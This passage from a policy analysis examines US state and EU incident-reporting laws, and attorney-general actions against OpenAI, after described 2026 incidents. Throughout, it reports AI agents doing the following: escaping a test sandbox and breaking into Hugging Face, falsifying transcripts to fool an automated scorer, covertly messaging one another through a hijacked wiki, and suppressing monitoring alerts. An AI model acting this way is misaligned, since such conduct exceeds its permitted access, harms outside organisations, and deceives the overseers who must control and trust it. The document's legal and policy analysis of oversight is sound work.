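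The same four categories appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

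The first three categories therefore require actual harm, and the second requires it on an enormous scale. If a thief copied a model's weights, or a company lost control of a model for a week, neither the first nor the third category would apply unless someone was hurt. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and it requires a report only if all of its conditions are met.

### The fourth category and the Hugging Face attack

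The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Two accounts from July disagree about whether it did. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the attack against each part of the fourth category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law and AI commentary, and found it unclear whether the category applied.

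The statute's text supports Arnold and Llerena. In its first reason, KQED overlooks the fourth category, which requires no injury or damage. In its second, it reads the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get round its controls. A test of whether a model will deceive its developer would be excluded, but a hacking test such as ExploitGym would not, even if a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during it.

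Arnold and Llerena noted that, as of July, public reporting also did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions from OpenAI. A month later, METR and Redwood reported that agents had falsified at least 96 transcripts.

The deception must be "against the frontier developer", which rules out some of the evidence. The agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description deceived Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The falsified transcripts fit better because they were meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents believed OpenAI was running. OpenAI could reply that it had never switched on such a scorer, so there was no monitoring to subvert. But the statute refers to deception used "to subvert" controls, which seems to describe the purpose of the deception and does not obviously require the deception to succeed.

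The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that an attack with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the same agents could have done far more damage if they had attacked a hospital network or a bank.

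As worded, the clause also requires the model to use *deceptive techniques* in a manner that demonstrates the increased risk, so the deception itself arguably has to be alarming. However, every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The break-in was much more alarming, but it was not mainly a deception of OpenAI.

OpenAI therefore has a good argument that it had no duty to report, though not for the reasons KQED gave. California's view that the attack fell below the threshold matters in practice because the state would have to bring any case, but a court could read the clause differently.

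More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the incident is reportable, even though reports are meant to produce that kind of information. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If California's 15-day deadline had started then, it would have expired on 4 August, more than a week before the investigators found the falsified transcripts.

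### What the states receive

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but many of its duties start in 2028. Only California's law was in force during the incidents of 2026.

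| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
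| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power over the rules | Can accept equivalent federal rules | Can make rules and consider further reporting requirements | Can accept equivalent federal rules and recommend changes to the legislature |

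The Illinois penalties and powers in the table come from the engrossed bill, a version that preceded final passage. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the deadlines and recipients in the enacted law.

A report to California can be very short. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section, it covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no specific power to demand logs, interview staff or run the model.

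METR and Redwood obtained much more under their agreement with OpenAI, including the agents' instructions and reasoning. Arnold and Llerena also wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and whether it had seen earlier warnings. Neither the agreement nor the statute obliged OpenAI to answer these questions.

The public will see even less than the state does. Developers submit reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of anonymised and combined information. It can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security.

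In the earlier example, a researcher found AI agents on a stranger's website. She could report this through the state's public channel, but she would have to explain why the incident qualified, and from outside the company she would have little way of knowing whether the agents had deceived their developer. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review hers.

In all three states, the penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under these laws if they don't. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine of this size will rarely outweigh the harm a company expects from disclosing an embarrassing incident, though a public lawsuit by an attorney general might.

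According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's legislature originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It greatly reduced them in an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026.

### Who can fill the gaps

California's SB 53 provides for regular review of only some of its terms, although a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. The department has no corresponding duty to review the definition of a critical safety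 incident, and only the legislature can change any of the four definitions.

In the language of incomplete contracts, California's legislature kept almost all residual control, while New York's gave some to its regulator. The new office can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It might use this power to require reports of attacks that fall outside the four categories, although a developer could object that an office cannot rewrite a definition the legislature chose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies this rulemaking power as one of the main differences between the two laws.

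SB 53 gives California two other ways to learn about incidents outside the definition. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A company cannot use a contract to prevent these disclosures.

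However, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If one of CAISI's testing agreements were a binding contract that required the developer to keep test findings secret, the developer could argue that the agreement overrode its duty to report an incident in that test to California, though this may never happen.

### Promises that a company writes for itself

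SB 53 also requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects the framework must address but leaves most of the substance to the company. A company that breaks its own framework risks the same penalty as one that fails to report an incident.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear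 to have put them in place.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In its safety report for the model, it said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him.

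This argument resembles a contract dispute. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often favour the party that didn't draft it, but they might not do the same for a framework that a statute required a company to write. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception does not cover breaking the framework, so an honest misreading would not automatically protect OpenAI. But a court may hesitate to punish a company for breaking a promise that nobody can interpret with confidence.

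The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project can publicise its complaint but not sue over it. The unions that signed the Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, could start arbitration themselves.

Even so, the framework duty is one of the law's more useful parts for unforeseen misconduct. The attorney general could have asked whether OpenAI followed its own framework before and during the attack on Hugging Face, even if the attack was not a critical safety incident. A framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

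The company can weaken this duty by changing the framework. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law sets a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. A company that expects penalties for breaking specific promises also has a reason to write vaguer ones.

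### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models on the European market. They must keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 3, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

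- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European definition is broader than the American one in most respects. It covers serious harm to a single person's health and serious property damage far below $1 billion. But it includes only harms that have already occurred, so it has no equivalent of the fourth American category, which can apply to a model's deception of its developer before any damage occurs.

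OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the code's deadlines as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack looks like a cybersecurity breach, so if the code covered the model involved, it gave OpenAI a clearer deadline than SB 53 did.

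The AI Office's powers give the EU a much bigger advantage over the American states.

| Duty or power | Article of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers must report serious incidents | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission can demand documents and information | 91 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission can evaluate a model | 92 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission can require measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | 93 | 2 August 2026 |
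| Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models | 101 | 2 August 2026 |

Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office carries out most of this work for the Commission.

The Commission can use these powers even if no serious incident has occurred. It can demand information to check whether a provider is complying with the Act. It can evaluate a model when that information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A company may therefore still have to explain an event after arguing successfully that it was not a "serious incident".

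The European Union's maximum fine is also larger. It is €15 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €500 million, whereas a company of about that size would risk at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

Until August 2026, however, the EU could not use these means to enforce the duty, so a provider could break Article 55 for a year without risking a fine from the Commission.

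### OpenAI's report on the German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company called the incident a case of misalignment, said the industry should agree on reporting standards for such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to Reuters reporting cited by TNW.

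Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, then confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when OpenAI sent it. The date matters because Article 55 requires a provider to report without undue delay. If OpenAI reported the incident soon after learning of it, the Commission knew before the public did and the reporting duty may have worked. If OpenAI waited until the researchers had exposed the wiki, the Commission learned little beyond what was already in the news.

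The date may also affect whether OpenAI can face a fine. A delay that ended before 2 August would probably be harder to punish than one that continued after the Commission gained its power to fine.

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. As TNW points out, nobody stole anything, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Thousands of unwanted posts on an abandoned website do not look like serious harm to property. OpenAI may have taken a cautious view of the definition, reported voluntarily, or known of consequences it has not disclosed. The Commission has not said which obligation the report fell under.

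Regnier's comments suggest the Commission is interested in what OpenAI plans to do next. He said incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. The Commission had published a template for these reports in November 2025. Regnier also said the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. The Commission had announced no enforcement action by then, but it could use Article 91 to request information missing from the report. SB 53 gave California's emergency office no such power. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident either.

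### Models that never reach the market

The second European gap is that Article 55 applies only to models that a provider has placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. OpenAI could therefore argue that the model was outside the Act and that Article 55 did not require it to report what the model did.

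Two passages in the Act make it harder to argue that everything before release is exempt. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from the *development* of their models. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory explanation, supports an exemption for some purely internal uses but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital can help a court interpret the Act but cannot create a duty on its own. Neither passage settles whether the obligations apply to a model that a company never intends to release.

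In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could not rely entirely on this argument, because a few of the agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had placed that model on the European market by then, the Commission could ask about the model's part in the attack and would learn something about the rest. TNW reports that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed whether the exemption might apply to the agents on the wiki.

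The American laws handle unreleased models better than the European duty, which may exclude the models that companies test with the fewest safeguards. California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents involving any frontier model, including one they have only started to train, and to state whether the incident involved internal use. However, the law covers too few events.

### The case for a broader trigger

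The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had a broader reporting trigger. According to text published by the New York State Senate, it covered any frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the other categories, which included the critical failure of technical controls. An incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody needed to be hurt and the model didn't need to deceive its developer.

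The Hugging Face attack would have fitted this definition much more easily, because the agents acted outside their task and OpenAI's controls failed. The company could have disputed only the increase in risk. The March 2026 amendment replaced the definition with California's before the law took effect.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September, Pho reports, he thought Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

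The main argument against a trigger as broad as New York's first one is that AI agents routinely do things nobody requested. The first pass of Anthropic's large transcript search flagged nearly 2% of them, but closer review found no new case as severe as the four already known. If companies reported every case that might count, a small state office would have little chance of finding the important ones. The increased-risk requirement would exclude many trivial cases, but it would also bring back the uncertainty that makes the fourth category hard to apply.

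The effort required is a weaker objection to reporting itself, because a report that contains a date, a reason and a short description takes little time to write. Arnold and Llerena argue that such requirements can cover a wide range of incidents, and that legislatures should use narrow triggers only for more demanding disclosures. Developers could send a brief notice first and the details after they have dealt with the incident, or report less urgent events periodically. Reporting in two stages would suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the most informative findings took weeks to emerge.

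Finding the incidents is much more expensive. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack while it was happening, and outsiders found the agents on the wiki. A duty that starts when a company *discovers* an incident gives it a reason not to look too hard. In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require companies to monitor models during development for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't easily afford them, but he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. California could limit this problem by applying the monitoring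 duty only to large developers, as it already does with the framework.

A company should also be able to tell when it is breaking the law. The present definition is narrow but still unclear, because deciding whether a model "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" requires judgement. A trigger based on unauthorised access would be clearer, since whether a model entered someone else's computer system without permission is usually a matter of fact. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, and would leave out most ordinary cheating on tests. It might miss the wiki, depending on whether the agents needed permission to post there. The regulator would therefore still need the power to add new kinds of incident, which New York's office may have and California's does not.

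Arnold and Llerena favour such rulemaking powers, partly because some kinds of incident will become less worth reporting once governments understand them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The speed of change is a good reason to let companies design their own safety measures, but it is also a reason not to fix the list of reportable incidents in a statute.

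On 10 November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology changes quickly. By that standard, the fourth category is badly drafted, because it may have excluded one of the most informative incidents of the year. The report is advice to the state and does not change the definition. Since working on it, one of the writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state needs people with this expertise, but the companies it oversees are hiring from the same small group.

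## State attorneys general and OpenAI's agreement with California

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, although the state had said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied mainly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is decades older than modern AI and does not mention it.

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, and most American states elect theirs. Every state bans deceptive business practices in some form, and many also ban unfair ones. These bans are general, and courts decide what they cover. Florida's statute, for example, covers "unconscionable, deceptive, or unfair acts or practices", and courts are supposed to read it broadly, as OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains.

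A request for documents can be just as broad. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI in June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, which includes "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users. An attorney general can ask whether a company misled its customers about a flattering chatbot, even though legislators did not have such chatbots in mind when they wrote consumer laws.

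### From preservation demand to settlement

Attorneys general usually use their tools in the order below. Except in a settlement, they have to show more as the consequences for the company become more serious.

| Tool | What the attorney general must show | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation demand | Nothing | Puts the company on notice that a court may punish it for destroying evidence |
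| Subpoena | If the company objects, that the inquiry is within the office's authority and the request is relevant and not too vague | Documents and answers |
| Lawsuit | At first, only allegations that would amount to a violation if true | Evidence-gathering under a judge's supervision |
| Injunction | Before trial, usually a good chance of winning and that the balance of harms favours an order; after trial, a violation | An order to change what the company does |
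| Penalty | A violation and, in some states, a guilty state of mind | Money for the state |
| Settlement | Nothing, if the company agrees | Whatever the two sides negotiate |

Subpoena power gives an attorney general a large advantage over a contractual overseer. In 1950 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency with this power can investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law, and California's courts apply a similar test. An attorney general therefore doesn't have to prove a violation first or negotiate a scope clause. But if the company refuses to comply, the office has to ask a court to compel it.

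Some states require an extra step before a lawsuit. Florida law requires the Attorney General's Office to determine that suing serves the public interest, and the office said in its June 2026 complaint against OpenAI that it had done so. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida can collect these penalties only if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

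California has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. A 2020 ruling by the state's supreme court also lets a judge decide such a case without a jury. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. One defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million customers who had read a misleading promise about safety.

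### The letter from 15 states

On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states, including Alabama, Florida, Montana and Texas, wrote to Altman. They said OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They did not need to name a statute or explain which consumers OpenAI had misled at this stage, and they did not do so.

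The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material and warned that a court could impose sanctions if it did not. The list covered earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, employees' concerns about safeguards, the rules for running tests safely, and OpenAI's own investigation. METR and Redwood Research had agreed five days earlier not to examine most of these subjects. The request also covered everything relating to the unreleased model, which METR and Redwood could not run. In a lawsuit, a state could at least ask a judge to order access to the model.

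The letter also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity, and that it stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could do so safely. The demand to stop testing had no legal force without a court order. OpenAI did restrict some of its work that summer, but it had ended all use of the research model nine days before the letter, so the letter didn't cause that decision.

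### Alabama, California and Delaware investigate

On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) went further and issued a subpoena to OpenAI's non-profit parent and its operating companies under section 8-19-9 of the state's code. The subpoena defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include every event described in OpenAI's blog post about the attack and any event relating to one of those. If a related break-in came to light later, the subpoena would probably already cover it.

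The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced that it wanted to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The difficulty is that the agents attacked a company during an internal test, and Alabama would have to connect that to a deceptive trade practice, perhaps through OpenAI's public statements about safety. CNN reported that the subpoena called for documents on OpenAI's safety protocols and its models' behaviour, and that OpenAI promised to give the authorities a technical report. OpenAI published the report two days later. Alabama does not appear to have announced any result since.

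California announced a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware followed with an investigative subpoena, which Baker reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). California Attorney General Bonta sued two weeks later.

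In his complaint, he claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate protections and by deceiving the public about its safeguards. He also claims that the company is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also seeks repayment of money that people and organisations lost.

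*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". It can still be called unforeseen misconduct, since a company can have good reason to expect an event that no law has named. Bonta will presumably use the warnings that OpenAI's staff had in May and June to argue that the company should have stopped sooner.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. The company pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misalignment, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

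Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes his allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. METR and Redwood, two non-profits working at OpenAI's invitation with no power to compel disclosure, had obtained about 1,300 transcripts within three weeks of their agreement. If Bonta's account is accurate, his subpoenas initially produced much less.

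The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Bonta may have asked for different things than METR and Redwood did, and OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. But OpenAI had a good reason to treat them differently. Anything it gave Bonta could become evidence against it, while METR and Redwood couldn't sue it and had agreed to let it redact their report. A power to punish can therefore make a company less open, at least until a judge orders it to produce its records. Bonta can now ask for such an order in the lawsuit.

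By 5 December 2026 the suit was less than three weeks old, and none of these inquiries appears to have produced an injunction, a penalty or a settlement over the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number alone doesn't show how serious those incidents were, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

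### The memorandum of October 2025

California and Delaware also have an older relationship with OpenAI. Their attorneys general supervise the company under charity law because it began as a Delaware non-profit and holds charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, formally represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means everyone, because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

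In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the non-profit would no longer oversee its commercial business. It changed the plan at the prompting of Attorneys General Jennings of Delaware and Bonta of California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI instead created a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the non-profit's control. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the non-profit's stake of about 26% at $130 billion and reported that critics thought the non-profit had control in name only.

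In a memorandum of understanding signed on 27 October 2025 and published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), OpenAI made a series of promises and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Jennings issued a separate statement of no objection the next day, subject to similar commitments.

| Subject | California's memorandum | Delaware's announced conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions by the company's directors | Must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The same |
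| Safety and Security Committee | Belongs to the non-profit and can halt releases; has an effective approval right by contract | Belongs to the non-profit and can halt releases |
| Separate directors | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other sit only on the non-profit's board | The same |
| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days before certain changes of control, mission, voting rights or headquarters; advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance |
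| Meetings | Senior company staff each quarter or more often as needed; a committee of the non-profit twice a year | None listed |
| Experts | OpenAI pays reasonable costs, but only for reviewing the changes that need 21 days' notice | None listed |
| Disputes | Superior Court in San Francisco | None listed |
| Duration | Until both sides agree in writing to end it | None listed |

The safety committee's power is well suited to unforeseen misconduct because the committee can require protective measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This gives it residual control over dangers that the thresholds overlooked. But the committee is part of OpenAI's non-profit board, so the attorneys general secured that control for people inside the organisation. Neither attorney general can halt a release under these terms.

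The duty to consider only the mission also applies narrowly under the memorandum, to the company's directors and the members of the safety committee. When agents' suspicious activity came to light in June 2026, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. To find a breach of the duty, a court would have to find that the directors or the committee made the relevant decision or wrongly failed to make one.

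The information rights concern OpenAI's structure more than its models. OpenAI's non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it lets the company move its headquarters out of the state, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to notify anyone when its agents break into another company. OpenAI must supply "timely information about its operations" for the regular meetings, and Bonta's office could argue that this includes a serious incident. OpenAI could reply that the parties specified notice duties for some events and did not include incidents. Bonta's office could also ask for an extra meeting.

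If OpenAI breaks a promise, California can go to court, though the memorandum sets no penalty. A judge could order OpenAI to do what it promised, such as name the missing director, which would be more useful to an overseer than damages. METR has never announced a comparable right against OpenAI or Anthropic. California's agreement has no expiry date, and OpenAI cannot end it alone, whereas Anthropic's agreement with METR was to last eight weeks.

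### What the memorandum adds

California's agreement binds OpenAI, but a state attorney general doesn't need one to investigate or sue the company. Alabama had no such agreement and could still issue a subpoena, and Florida had sued OpenAI in June without one. Coverage of California's inquiry could leave the impression that the agreement gave Bonta special jurisdiction over OpenAI's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, introduced him as an official who had signed a "binding agreement" that required security commitments.

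Bonta's lawsuit doesn't seem to depend on the memorandum either. The Associated Press and Smalley describe claims under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, and neither mentions a claim for breach of the memorandum. Bonta filed his November suit in San Francisco's Superior Court. OpenAI accepted that court's jurisdiction for disputes under the memorandum, but the court could hear ordinary cases against the company anyway because it is based in the city.

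California and Delaware have more authority over OpenAI than most states, but it comes from charity law and predates the restructuring. OpenAI had to bargain because of that authority. Bonta could have objected to the restructuring but agreed not to in return for OpenAI's promises. He is therefore both a regulator and, through the rights he gained by agreement, a contractual overseer. Unlike METR, he keeps his other powers if the agreement fails, because under the memorandum he "reserves all rights and waives none."

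The memorandum mainly adds the meetings, the advance notice, the payment for experts and specific promises about the safety committee. These help because Bonta would otherwise have to rely on directors' general legal duties to the mission, which don't specify who chairs a committee or how often it shares information. He could probably get much of the same information by subpoena, but only after deciding to investigate, and regular meetings might alert him to a problem earlier.

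Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks. He did not say whether OpenAI contacted the office under the memorandum, or whether the office knew anything about the incident before the public did on 21 July. He later complained that OpenAI withheld information, which suggests that the meetings did not give him what he wanted.

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. These conditions mostly concern what OpenAI told him before the restructuring, and OpenAI says its agents first messaged each other in May 2026, seven months after it. If Bonta found that OpenAI had misled him in 2025, he might have a case for withdrawing his approval, but a court would be reluctant to reverse a completed restructuring worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

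Outsiders know little about how the promises have worked in practice. A September assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, found a mixed record. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance, which is evidence that it can act.

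The campaign could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation, but the committee's members are part-time and the campaign found no sign that they had dedicated staff. OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board, although it had until late October to do so. It also had not publicly defined "safety and security", the phrase that determines what the committee can approve or refuse.

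### Objections to general powers

Critics can object that a company doesn't know what a general power requires until a judge decides. The Unfair Competition Law contains no standard for isolating AI agents during a test. OpenAI can also point out that California wrote a law specifically for frontier AI and then said that this law did not require the attack to be reported. Using a vaguer law to punish the same event may seem unfair.

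SB 53 governs reporting, however, and an event can be unlawful even if nobody had to report it. The California Attorney General's Office also issued legal advisories in 2025 on how existing law applies to AI, so OpenAI had some warning. The objection has less force against Bonta's deception claim, because a judge can compare OpenAI's public statements with what it did. But a judge may have to invent a safety standard to decide whether the company's tests were unfair or a public nuisance. The nuisance claim looks especially difficult because the attack directly harmed only a few organisations, so Bonta has to rely heavily on the danger to everyone else.

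The deception claim also has a weakness, because it depends on the company having promised something. An attorney general has less basis for such a claim against a developer that says little about its safeguards. If California wins on this ground alone, other companies may make fewer promises.

General powers are also slow. Fifteen weeks passed between the states' letter and California's lawsuit, and a trial could be years away, by which time OpenAI will have replaced its models many times. By contrast, METR and Redwood published their findings four weeks after signing their agreement. An attorney general can ask for an injunction before trial if the danger is urgent, and a pending case gives a company some reason to be careful. These partly make up for the delay, but neither gives the public an early account of what happened.

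Attorneys general know less about AI than METR does. The 15 states based their letter on public reporting and repeated the claim that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, which METR and Redwood later found mostly wrong. Such a mistake matters little in a letter asking for evidence, but in an injunction it could force a company to fix the wrong problem. The offices can hire experts, as Delaware did when it retained lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company for the restructuring. They can also use other people's work, as Bonta's complaint does when it cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and its later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. But a state that relies on such publications learns only what the company chose to investigate and release, unless it obtains the underlying records.

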